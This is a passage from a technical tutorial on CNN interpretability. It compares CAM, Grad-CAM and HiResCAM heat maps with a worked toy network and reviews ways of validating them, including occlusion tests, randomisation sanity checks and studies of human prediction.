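Displaying the map also loses information. Programs usually remove negative values and scale the rest to the range 0 to 1, so the brightest spot looks equally bright whether the class scored high or low. In *CAPE*, Chowdhury, Liao and colleagues show that a photograph of a Siberian husky can have similar maps for "Siberian husky" and "Alaskan malamute", and they argue that subtracting one map from the other is not meaningful. This is true of the rescaled maps, but the raw maps can be subtracted because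 the mean of their difference equals the difference between the two logits, apart from the biases.

Probabilities are harder to split, because the softmax function that produces them from logits isn't additive. CAPE gives every position its own class probabilities and a share of the total, so the values for a class add up to its predicted probability. This requires training a modified output layer, and the map explains that layer's predictions instead of the original network's.

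### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues introduced in *Grad-CAM* (2017), extends CAM to networks with other endings. It replaces the linear layer's weights with averaged gradients:

$$\alpha_k=\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k(x,y)},\qquad G(x,y)=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k\alpha_k\,a_k(x,y)\Big)$$

The weight α describes the effect of changing kernel *k*'s whole feature map evenly. If every cell rises by the same small amount, the score rises by *Z* times α times that amount. The ReLU removes positions where the weighted sum is negative. Selvaraju and colleagues attribute these positions mostly to other classes in the image.

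α is described as the importance of the feature map, but α alone doesn't measure a kernel's influence, because rescaling a kernel can change its gradients without changing the network's output.

Grad-CAM needed no retraining, and on VGG-16 its heat maps for the top class located objects about as well as CAM's, with an error of 56.5% compared with 57.2%. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiply the map by the result of guided backpropagation. For a photograph of a tiger cat, this "Guided Grad-CAM" shows stripes, which they consider important for the prediction. But guided backpropagation partly copies the input image, so the stripes might appear only because the cat has them.

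### One weight for a whole feature map

Grad-CAM can highlight a part of the image that has little effect on the score. In the four-kernel network, kernel 2's gradients are 2 in the top-left cell and 0 in the other three, so their average is 0.5. Grad-CAM uses 0.5 as the kernel's weight in every cell, including the bottom-right one, where the activation is 5. The weights for kernels 1, 3 and 4 are 0.1, 0.25 and 0, and the full map is [1 0.75; 0.6 3.1]. The map is brightest at the bottom right, which supplies only 0.6 of the 8.2.

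Draelos and Carin (2020), in *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks*, remove the averaging. HiResCAM multiplies each activation by the gradient at its own position, then adds up the products over the kernels:

$$H(x,y)=\sum_k a_k(x,y)\,\frac{\partial S}{\partial a_k(x,y)}$$

The heat map adds up these products across kernels, whereas the activation-times-gradient score adds them up across positions to rank the kernels.

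| | Top left | Top right | Bottom left | Bottom right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kernel 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| Kernel 2 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Kernel 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Kernel 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| HiResCAM | 4 | 3 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 8.2 |
| Grad-CAM | 1 | 0.75 | 0.6 | 3.1 | 5.45 |

The entries of the HiResCAM map, [4 3; 0.6 0.6], add up to the score. Crediting kernel 4 instead of kernel 3 for their tied value would give the same map, so merging avoids having to divide credit between them. But the merged map doesn't show which kernels produced a bright spot. Saving the products before adding them up makes it possible to identify both the influential regions and the kernels responsible.

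Grad-CAM can estimate a kernel's total contribution almost correctly but assign it to the wrong location. For example, kernel 2 adds 3.5 to the Grad-CAM map, close to its true contribution of 4, but 2.5 of that falls on the bottom-right cell.

### When the two maps agree

Draelos and Carin prove that HiResCAM is exact for a network whose last convolutional layer feeds directly into one linear layer. The gradient of the logit with respect to each cell is then that cell's weight, so HiResCAM shows the same products that the linear layer adds up. These products sum to the logit minus the bias.

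Averaging the gradients makes no difference if they are the same at every position. With global average pooling and one linear layer, the gradient in every cell of a kernel's map is *w*/*Z*, the kernel's weight divided by the number of cells. CAM, Grad-CAM and HiResCAM then give the same map up to a constant factor, which disappears when the map is rescaled for display. Draelos and Carin list ResNet, GoogLeNet and DenseNet as networks of this kind. The gradients are also uniform if several layers follow the pooling, because those layers receive only the mean of each map. In that case, though, the products of gradients and activations may not add up to the logit.

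The maps can differ when the layers after the last convolution treat positions differently, as VGG-16's fully connected layers do. With several such layers, neither method is guaranteed to highlight the regions the network used. Saturation can then distort HiResCAM's maps, as it does the gradient-based kernel rankings.

To compare the methods, Draelos and Carin trained variants of ResNet-34 and DenseNet-121 without the pooling on PASCAL VOC 2012, a set of photographs with outlined objects. They report zero error for HiResCAM in every class and a positive error for Grad-CAM. This follows from the proof and is not a separate test, because their ground truth is the same set of products that HiResCAM computes.

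Their survey of online workers is more informative about how the maps differ. Workers compared 250 pairs of maps and, for most classes, more often judged Grad-CAM's highlights to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For dogs, they chose Grad-CAM's highlight as the larger one in 71% of answers and HiResCAM's in 14%. In chest scans, Grad-CAM sometimes highlighted the heart or body wall for a lung abnormality, while HiResCAM highlighted the lungs.

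### A network that cannot see part of the image

A stricter test is to build a network that can't use part of the image and check whether its heat maps are dark there. In *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024) did this in theory and then with a trained network.

Their theorem concerns an untrained network with one convolutional layer, a ReLU, max-pooling and one linear layer. The linear layer has a separate weight for each position, and its weights for the lower half of the pooled maps are zero. All other weights are drawn independently from the same zero-mean Gaussian. If the network has more than 20 kernels, the expected Grad-CAM value is positive wherever the underlying image patch isn't completely black, even in the half with zero weights. HiResCAM would give zero for the feature-map cells in that half.

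The theorem is weaker than it may sound because Grad-CAM's ReLU rules out negative values, so the expected value at a position is positive unless the map is always zero there. With random weights, the sum before the ReLU is as likely to be negative as positive, so any given position would be zero in about half of such networks. The theorem's linear layer also differs from ResNet's, which comes after pooling and so has no weights that can apply to only half of the positions.

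For the experiment, Taimeskhanov and colleagues trained a version of VGG-16 on ImageNet. They removed the last pooling layer and permanently zeroed the first fully connected layer's weights for the bottom 9 of the 14 rows in the final feature maps. The network still uses more than the top five-fourteenths of the image, because the receptive fields of the remaining five rows extend further down. By the formulas given earlier, the lowest of these rows is centred at pixel 71.5 and has a receptive field 196 pixels tall, which ends at pixel 169. The bottom 54 rows of pixels, or 24% of the image, are therefore unused.

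The masked network ranked the correct class among its top five for 87.0% of validation images, compared with 90.4% for the same network without the mask.

Taimeskhanov and colleagues then made two sets of 100 images, with one image per animal class. In STACK-MIX, the top 170 rows come from one photograph and the bottom 54 from another of the same class. In STACK-GEN, an image generator drew one animal on top of another of its kind, and the researchers cropped each picture so that one animal was mostly in the unused band. An animal in that band could easily make a heat map that wrongly highlights it look convincing.

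The table gives the relative strength of each method's map in the unused band. To calculate it, Taimeskhanov and colleagues took the square root of the sum of the map's squared values within the band and divided it by the same quantity for the whole map.

| Method | How it weights each feature map | STACK-MIX | STACK-GEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | Average gradient | 22.7% | 21.6% |
| Grad-CAM++ | Positive gradients, adjusted by higher derivatives | 28.8% | 28.5% |
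| XGrad-CAM | Average gradient, adjusted by activation | 23.8% | 22.8% |
| Score-CAM | Score after masking the image with the map | 19.9% | 18.5% |
| Opti-CAM | Weights that maximise the masked image's score | 32.7% | 32.0% |
| Ablation-CAM | Drop in score when the map is set to zero | 21.0% | 20.8% |
| Eigen-CAM | No class gradient | 51.7% | 55.8% |
| HiResCAM | Separate gradient for each cell | 0% | 0% |

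Each percentage is the square root of the band's share of the map's summed squares, not its share of the total brightness. An even grey map would score 49%, because the band covers 24% of the image. If Grad-CAM scores 22.7% on an image, only about 5% of the map's summed squares lie in the band. Most of the methods therefore concentrate on the part of the image that the network can use, but they still highlight pixels that can't affect the prediction.

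Better weights don't solve the problem if each feature map still has only one weight. Ablation-CAM directly measures the effect of removing each kernel, but its heat map for the toy network is [0.98 0; 0.88 3.32]. The bottom right is still the brightest, and the top right is zero because removing kernel 3 or kernel 4 alone doesn't change the score.

HiResCAM has the opposite problem. Its map is blank over the bottom 61% of the image, but only the bottom 24% can't affect the prediction. The 37% in between can affect it because it lies within the receptive fields of the five feature-map rows that the next layer uses. HiResCAM correctly shows which feature-map cells that layer uses, but enlarging the map to the size of the image doesn't show how far their receptive fields extend. Finding the pixels that affect the prediction requires tracing contributions all the way back to the image, as the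 contribution maps in the previous section do.

### Reasons to keep using Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM is still common, and *Grad-CAM for Visualizing Attention Regions of PCA and SVM Layers* (2025) lists 31,032 citations for it. The best argument for using it is that averaging the gradients does no harm at the last layer of a network with global average pooling. It is also quick to compute, needing one forward pass and part of a backward pass. Selvaraju and colleagues found its maps very similar to those made by occluding parts of the image, which take far longer to compute. However, HiResCAM needs the same gradients, so speed is no reason to prefer Grad-CAM to it.

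Grad-CAM's larger highlights can help outline objects. In Draelos and Carin's experiments, they overlapped slightly better with the true outlines than HiResCAM's did. The average intersection over union was 31.8% for Grad-CAM and 29.1% for HiResCAM on the ResNet variant, and 29.4% and 28.9% on the DenseNet variant. Draelos and Carin reject overlap as a test of an explanation because a network may recognise a train by its tracks, and a correct map should then highlight the tracks.

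Variants whose heat maps look more detailed aren't necessarily better. *Toward Deployable Bangla Sign Language Recognition with Expert-Validated Data* (2026) compares Grad-CAM with Grad-CAM++ on 200 images of hand signs. Deleting pixels from brightest to dimmest in the heat map lowered the predicted class's probability faster with Grad-CAM. The probability averaged 0.081 over the whole deletion, compared with 0.110 for Grad-CAM++. Restoring pixels in the same order also raised the probability faster with Grad-CAM, with an average of 0.888 compared with 0.774. The Grad-CAM++ maps fitted tightly around the fingers, but the network also used the rest of the hand.

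A third measure in the same paper, how much the network's confidence drops when it sees only the highlighted region, is less fair because a larger highlight preserves more of the image. The drop was 54% with Grad-CAM and 97% with Grad-CAM++. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* finds no consistent ranking of CAM methods across networks and settings, although Score-CAM did better than most.

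Researchers need to state which layer they used, whichever method they choose. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (2026) recommends this for medical images and warns that Grad-CAM may highlight the background or imaging artefacts. The map may be wrong, or the network may rely on that part of the image, and researchers can't tell which from the heat map alone.

### Maps from intermediate layers

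Grad-CAM and HiResCAM agree at the last layer of a ResNet but can disagree in its middle layers. Because of the convolutions and ReLUs that follow a middle layer, a kernel's activation can affect the class score in one place but not in another, so its gradients vary across the image. Selvaraju and colleagues found that Grad-CAM was much worse at telling classes apart when applied to a ResNet's shallower layers.

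Earlier layers are still attractive because their grids are finer. *Explainable AI in Speaker Recognition* (2026) presents LayerCAM as multiplying activations and gradients cell by cell, like HiResCAM. *Combi-CAM* (2026), which combines layers to explain predictions of where a photograph was taken, describes LayerCAM as merging maps from different stages by taking the maximum at each pixel.

*Winsor-CAM* (2025) computes Grad-CAM maps for every convolutional layer, enlarges them, and adds them up with a weight for each layer. The averaging error can therefore enter at every intermediate layer. The method derives the layer weights from the kernels' Grad-CAM weights and limits extreme values at a percentile the user chooses. The layer weights may depend on arbitrary scaling, because the Grad-CAM weights do.

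*Neuron Abandoning Attention Flow* (Liao, Gao and Zhang, 2024) presents a method designed to remove activity that later layers don't use. In the toy network, kernel 2's bottom-right cell is one such "abandoned" neuron for the first class. The method works backwards from the network's decision, using inverses of the intermediate layers to reconstruct feature maps without the abandoned neurons, and produces a map at each layer. Liao and colleagues applied it to nine networks. The method targets Grad-CAM's fault directly, but a ReLU turns every negative input into zero, so its output alone isn't enough to recover the input. The reconstructed maps therefore depend partly on how the method handles the missing information.

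Another approach is to design the network so that its raw feature maps are already class maps. *End-to-end Feature Alignment* (Farvardin and Chapman, 2026) assigns about six of the last layer's feature maps to each class in its 100-class networks and uses their average as the class's score. Every cell in a class's maps then has the same positive gradient, and every other map has a gradient of zero. Averaging the class's maps therefore gives its Grad-CAM map without a backward pass, and a kernel's activity in this layer matches its influence on its class.

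To keep the channels in the same order throughout the network, each layer *L* mixes its input with a limited amount of new output:

$$X_L=\mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\big(1-\tfrac{1}{L}\big)X_{L-1}+\tfrac{1}{L}\tanh F(X_{L-1})\Big)$$

where *F* is the layer's convolutional block. The new part has a weight of one half in layer 2 but only about 4% in layer 24, the last, so the maps change gradually in the later layers. For one photograph of a stork, the early maps were active over the grass. This faded after layer 9, and from layer 12 the maps closely matched Grad-CAM. For a photograph of a crate, the strong correlation began only at layer 21.

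Farvardin and Chapman also removed pixels in an order set by each map and measured accuracy on 100 ImageNet classes. Their maps and Grad-CAM's both did better than random removal, and both did better at layer 24 than at layer 18. Two slower methods that repeatedly cover parts of the image did best when up to 20% of the pixels were gone. Farvardin and Chapman state that they removed the most important pixels first, but their discussion of accuracy rising as irrelevant pixels disappeared fits the reverse order.

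The network reached 81.8% accuracy on these classes, compared with 83.4% for a ResNet-18 trained the standard way. Its early maps show which classes' channels are active at each depth, but Farvardin and Chapman didn't test whether that early activity affects the prediction. In an ordinary network, channels aren't assigned to fixed classes, so averaging all of a layer's feature maps would only show where the layer is active.

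## Testing a kernel's map

A kernel's map predicts the effect of changing the image, and this prediction is easy to test. If an activation attribution map is right, changing the pixels that are bright in the map will change the kernel's activation. For a contribution map, the same test should change the target score through that kernel.

### Covering the region

You can test a kernel's map by covering the highlighted region, running the network again, and recording the kernel's activation and the target score. Repeating this with other regions of equal size and shape gives a baseline, which is necessary because covering almost any part of a photograph can lower the score a little.

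In the four-kernel network, each feature-map cell depends on one quarter of the image. The table assumes that a covered quarter gives zero activation in every kernel.

| Quarter covered | Fall in kernel 2's summed activation (from 7) | Fall in the score (from 8.2) | Part of that fall through kernel 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top left | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Top right | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |
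| Bottom right | 5 | 0.6 | 0 |

Covering the bottom-right quarter, where kernel 2 is most active, removes most of that kernel's activation but lowers the score by only 0.6, and the drop comes entirely through kernel 1. A map of kernel 2 that is brightest in that quarter is therefore correct as an activation attribution map but wrong as a contribution map. Researchers need to measure both the activation and the score to tell which kind of map they have confirmed.

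The last column needs an extra run, because covering part of the image affects every kernel at once. We save kernel 2's feature map from a run on the covered image, then run the original image with the saved map in place of kernel 2's own. Any change in the score must come through kernel 2. The change is 4 when the top-left quarter is covered and 0 when the bottom-right quarter is covered.

One can also do the reverse, covering the quarter while holding the kernel's feature map at its original values. The two tests agree for kernel 2 but not for kernel 3. With the top-right quarter covered, holding kernel 3's map prevents the entire drop of 3, but inserting its saved map into the original run changes nothing, because kernel 4 still contributes the 3. A disagreement like this suggests that another kernel can have the same effect.

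Covering can also miss a region that matters. If a photograph shows two wheels and the score depends on the stronger response, covering either wheel alone may leave the score unchanged. An insertion test can help because it restores pixels instead of removing them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives a blurred image as one possible starting point, and restoring either wheel to it would bring back the response.

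Control regions should have about as much contrast as the highlighted region, and some should fall on the main object. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) compared pairs of patches covering different parts of the same photograph. Predicting that the patch over the less varied pixels would lower a unit's activation less was right 63% of the time, without using any information about the unit. A control patch over clear sky therefore makes the test too easy.

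### Choosing the fill

The result of covering a region of the image can depend on what covers it. Researchers have used a constant colour, neighbouring patches of the image, and a blurred copy, as Zhuang and colleagues note in their review of earlier work.

Kernel 2 has the weight rows (1, −1) and (0, 1) and a bias of −1. If every pixel in a quarter has the value *v*, the kernel's weighted sum there is *v* − *v* + *v* − 1 = *v* − 1, so the activation after covering a quarter depends on the fill value.

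| Fill | Top-left activation (originally 2) | Bottom-right activation (originally 5) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| The quarter's own average (0.75 or 1.75) | 0 | 0.75 |
| 4 | 3 | 3 |

Covering the top-left quarter with a fill of 4 raises kernel 2's part of the score from 4 to 6. Someone who tried only that fill would conclude that the quarter had been lowering the score.

In a real photograph, blurring avoids the false edges that a patch adds, but it keeps the colours and the coarse shapes. Zhuang and colleagues found a first-layer kernel in VGG-16 that seemed to respond purely to green. Such a kernel would respond to a blurred lawn much as it does to a sharp one, so a blurred cover could make the lawn look irrelevant. It's best to try at least two quite different fills and to distrust any effect that appears with only one of them. (The choice of a replacement value for an ablated kernel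 raises the same problem.)

### Randomizing the weights

Covering parts of the image tests one map at a time. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018) proposes a test of the method that draws the maps. The test replaces the network's learned weights with random ones and draws the map again. If the map hardly changes, it can't be explaining anything the network learned.

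Adebayo and colleagues randomized the layers cumulatively from the output down, and also one at a time. In a related test, they shuffled the labels of the training images, trained a new network until it had memorized over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of the network trained on the correct labels.

Plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM changed substantially when the weights were randomized, while guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM stayed almost the same. Nie and colleagues had already shown that guided backpropagation partly copies the image. For integrated gradients and gradient times pixel value, the result depended on how the maps were compared. On a photograph of a junco, the bird was still visible after several blocks of Inception-v3 had been randomized, and the rank correlation between the maps' absolute values stayed high. With the signs included, the correlation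 fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so some of the image appears in the map whatever the weights are.

A method can pass this test and still produce misleading maps. Grad-CAM passes, yet it highlighted the part of the image that Taimeskhanov and colleagues' masked VGG-16 couldn't use.

The test needs adapting for a single kernel. Randomizing the layers after the kernel can't change its activation attribution map, so randomization has to start at the kernel's layer or an earlier one. Randomizing layers either before or after the kernel should change a contribution map.

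### The dispute over randomization

*Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (Binder, Weber and colleagues, 2022) showed that a useless map can get an excellent result on this test. The usual measure, structural similarity, includes the covariance between the two maps, which is close to zero if each map is fresh random noise. Noise therefore appears highly sensitive to the weights. The test also favours noisy methods, such as plain gradients, over smooth ones.

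Their other objection is that a correct map should sometimes stay similar after weights are randomized. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, the output can't depend on it, whatever the weights above them, so the lake should remain dark in the map. Binder and colleagues randomized VGG-16 above layer 12 and drew maps with layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). Faces, hats and the outline of a fish stood out before and after, while water and grass did not. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry information around each randomized layer. The logits before and after randomizing a layer were clearly correlated, so a faithful map shouldn't have changed completely either.

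They also compared the methods in a covering test, using patches from a blurred copy of the image. Guided backpropagation and several versions of LRP predicted the effect of covering substantially better than the gradient, gradient times pixel value or integrated gradients, although guided backpropagation does much worse than those three under randomization. The covering result doesn't fully settle the doubts about guided backpropagation. A map that partially copies the image is bright on objects and their outlines, and covering those tends to do damage in any network, so the map could do fairly well without depending much on the network it is supposed to explain.

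The test's result also depends on the images. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided backpropagation passed a modified version of the test on this task, because its map for the trained network highlighted the relevant object and differed visibly from its map for a random network. Ordinary photographs often have one main object, which can dominate both maps.

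*Sanity Checks Revisited* (Hedström et al., 2023) proposed two fixes. One reduces the effect of noise by sampling. The other randomizes the whole network and measures how much more complex the map becomes, which avoids comparing two maps.

The result of a randomization test can depend on the similarity measure. Cosine similarity is high for any two smooth maps without negative values. For example, [5 4; 4 4] and [4 4; 4 5] have a cosine similarity of 0.986, although their brightest cells are in opposite corners. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), a study of a vision transformer, the cosine similarity for one set of maps was 0.963 after full randomization, which by itself would suggest a clear failure. The overlap between the brightest 10% of patches, however, was 0.109, about what chance would give.

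Some failures are clear by several measures. After *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) randomized the last three layers of VGG-16, maps from the SplitLRP method still had a rank correlation of about 1.00 with the originals. Binder and colleagues' argument explains why a map might keep some of its structure, but an almost identical pixel ranking suggests that SplitLRP's maps hardly depend on how the final layers use the features below them.

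### Can people predict the result?

A correct picture of what a kernel responds to may still not help people predict what it will do. Zimmermann and colleagues tested this in 2021 with the kernels of GoogLeNet. For each kernel, they took a photograph that activated it strongly and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 patch filled with the average colour of the pixels it hid. They put one patch where it reduced the kernel's mean activation most and the other where it left the activation highest. Participants had to pick the copy that activated the kernel more, so guessing would be right half the time.

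Each of five groups of 50 people saw different reference images for the kernel:

- synthetic images optimised to activate it
- the photographs that activated it most
- a mixture of the two
- photographs blurred everywhere except at the patch that mattered most to the kernel
- no reference images

The group without references was right 60% of the time. Synthetic images raised this to 67%, and the other three kinds of reference gave between 66% and 67%. The differences between the four kinds were not statistically significant. Two of the researchers took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the recruits, so the recruits' carelessness is unlikely to explain the low scores. Always choosing the copy that left more of the main object visible would have been right 63% of the time.

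These results are discouraging, since the two patches were the most and least harmful possible for each photograph. But the participants saw examples of what activates the kernel, not a map of the photograph, so the study tested whether they understood the kernel well enough to work out the location themselves. Accuracy varied a lot between kernels and tended to be higher when the two patches' effects differed more.

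*Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023) tested 767 units from nine networks, ranging from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. This time, people saw reference images and chose which of two different photographs activated the unit more. With natural reference images, they chose correctly around 80% of the time for all the networks, and none was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet.

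The 80% accuracy came from tests using photographs at the extremes of each unit's range. For two of the networks, Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test with slightly less extreme photographs, from the 99th percentile of activations. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with synthetic references it was close to chance. People could recognise a unit's strongest responses but understood much less about its ordinary ones.

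Even the 80% is partly an artefact. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) repeated the task in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, replacing the strongly activating references with photographs from the middle of each unit's activation range, which reveal little about the unit. People were still right 60% of the time for ResNet-50, because they could rule out one of the two photographs by seeing what the unit did not respond to.

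Colin and colleagues asked people to click on the place in a new photograph where they expected a feature to be active. On a scale where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect, the typical scores for six vision transformers ranged from 71 to 86. People were most confident about the features of DINOv2, the transformer with the lowest score. The researchers scored the clicks against heat maps, which may be wrong, although a second kind of heat map gave broadly the same ranking of the transformers.

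Human tests are too expensive for a whole network. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel estimated that testing GoogLeNet's roughly 7,000 units would cost about $25,000. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) introduced an automatic score that correlates well with the human results. This score could help researchers choose which kernels to study more closely.

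### When a kernel responds to several things

A map can pass every test on one photograph and still give the wrong idea of the kernel. Suppose a polysemantic kernel adds up the outputs of a wheel detector and a dog-face detector in the layer below. Its map correctly marks the wheel in a photograph of a car and the face in a photograph of a dog. But if wheels produce activations of up to 10 and faces only up to 6, the most activating photographs may all show wheels, and covering the wheel will lower the activation every time. The researcher would call the kernel a wheel detector and miss its response to faces.

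The usual explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that networks represent more features than they have channels by having features share channels. For example, two kernels could represent three patterns if wheels activated both, dog faces only the first, and grass only the second. Identifying a pattern would then require checking both kernels, and would work as long as dog faces and grass rarely appeared at the same position.

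Looking at photographs from a kernel's whole range of activations, and at those where it contributes most to different classes, can reveal its other patterns. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) automates part of this. It converts a kernel's example images into numerical descriptions of their meaning and calculates whether these descriptions fall into several distinct groups. The researchers checked this measure against people's judgements. The measure can only detect patterns that appear among the examples, so it would also miss the dog faces if every example showed a wheel.

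Researchers can search for combinations of channels directly with sparse autoencoders. In 2026, Melander and colleagues used CODEC, their contribution-based method, to find groups of channels in ResNet-50. These groups are the most relevant evidence here because removing them damaged performance on the intended class much more than on others. To check whether the groups were an accident of how they trained the autoencoder, they retrained it with different settings. Changing the random seed gave nearly identical results. When the autoencoder had only as many groups as the layer had channels, the results for later layers were less stable. Allowing more groups produced more that matched classes, but the extra ones seemed to repeat the same information.

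For the black widow class, different settings produced different numbers of matching groups, but the sum of the groups stayed very similar. The sum for a class is therefore more reliable than any single group, and a group's map may show only part of a pattern that another run would keep in one group.

CODEC's autoencoder also receives no information about location, because Melander and colleagues first add up each channel's contributions over all positions. If a kernel's contribution comes partly from a wheel in one corner and partly from a face in another, the autoencoder receives only the total. Colin and colleagues trained their autoencoder on each image patch separately, which keeps the positions, but they used vision transformers. The same approach would work on the cells of a convolutional layer, though we can't tell from their results how well.

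### Visualizations made to mislead

Synthetic images can also mislead. According to Zimmermann and colleagues, Geirhos and colleagues showed in 2023 that feature visualizations are not guaranteed to be reliable. A network can be altered so that a unit behaves normally on photographs but produces an unrelated visualization.

The trick depends on synthetic images looking different from photographs. Let *f* be the unit's normal response and *g* its response to some unrelated pattern, both between 0 and *M*. Add a detector *d* that gives 0 for photographs and 1 for the noise and artificial textures that appear during optimisation. The altered unit computes

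$$\mathrm{ReLU}(f-Md)+\mathrm{ReLU}\big(g-M(1-d)\big)$$

The output is *f* on a photograph, where *d* is 0, and *g* on a synthetic image, where *d* is 1. Feature visualization starts from noise and follows the gradient of *g*, so it produces the unrelated pattern. The network's predictions on photographs stay the same, so measuring accuracy wouldn't reveal the change.

An ordinary network is unlikely to contain such a detector by accident, but it may still process synthetic images differently from photographs. Covering tests are less vulnerable to this problem because most of the photograph stays intact. A crude patch could still set off the detector, though, which is another reason to use several fills.

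### A complete procedure

The steps below combine these tests with the earlier rankings and maps. The toy network provides examples for the first five.

1. **Choose the target score.** Decide which class, which images and which replacement values to use before looking at any maps, and keep some images aside for testing. Here the score is the first class's logit, 8.2, and the replacement value is zero.

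2. **Rank the kernels in two ways.** Use activation times gradient and single ablation. Kernel 2 comes first in both. The methods disagree about kernel 3, so remove it together with kernels that have similar feature maps. Removing it with kernel 4 does lower the score, so the pair belongs on the list.

3. **Draw both maps for each top kernel.** For kernel 2, they highlight opposite corners. Check once that the mapping method responds to random weights in the layers it is supposed to depend on.

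4. **Cover the region each map highlights.** Use at least two fills, and compare the results with those for matched control regions. Record the kernel's activation and the score. With the fill that gives zero activation, covering the top left lowers them by 2 and 4, and covering the bottom right lowers them by 5 and 0.6.

5. **Test the region and the kernel together.** Insert the kernel's feature map from the covered image into a run on the original image, and compare the fall with the fall from ablating the whole kernel. For kernel 2 and the top-left quarter, both are 4, so this region accounts for the kernel's entire effect. For the bottom-right quarter, the falls are 0 and 4.

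6. **Repeat on the images kept aside.** Include images where the kernel is only moderately active, and check whether its region keeps following the same pattern. With 19 control regions per image, a useless map would beat all of them in about 1 image in 20. If the highlighted region has the largest effect in 60 of 100 images, luck is not a plausible explanation.

7. **Repeat with random kernels from the same layer.** Choose kernels about as active as the top ones, then map, cover and ablate them in the same way. If their regions and ablations lower the score just as much, the ranking has not found anything special about the top kernels.
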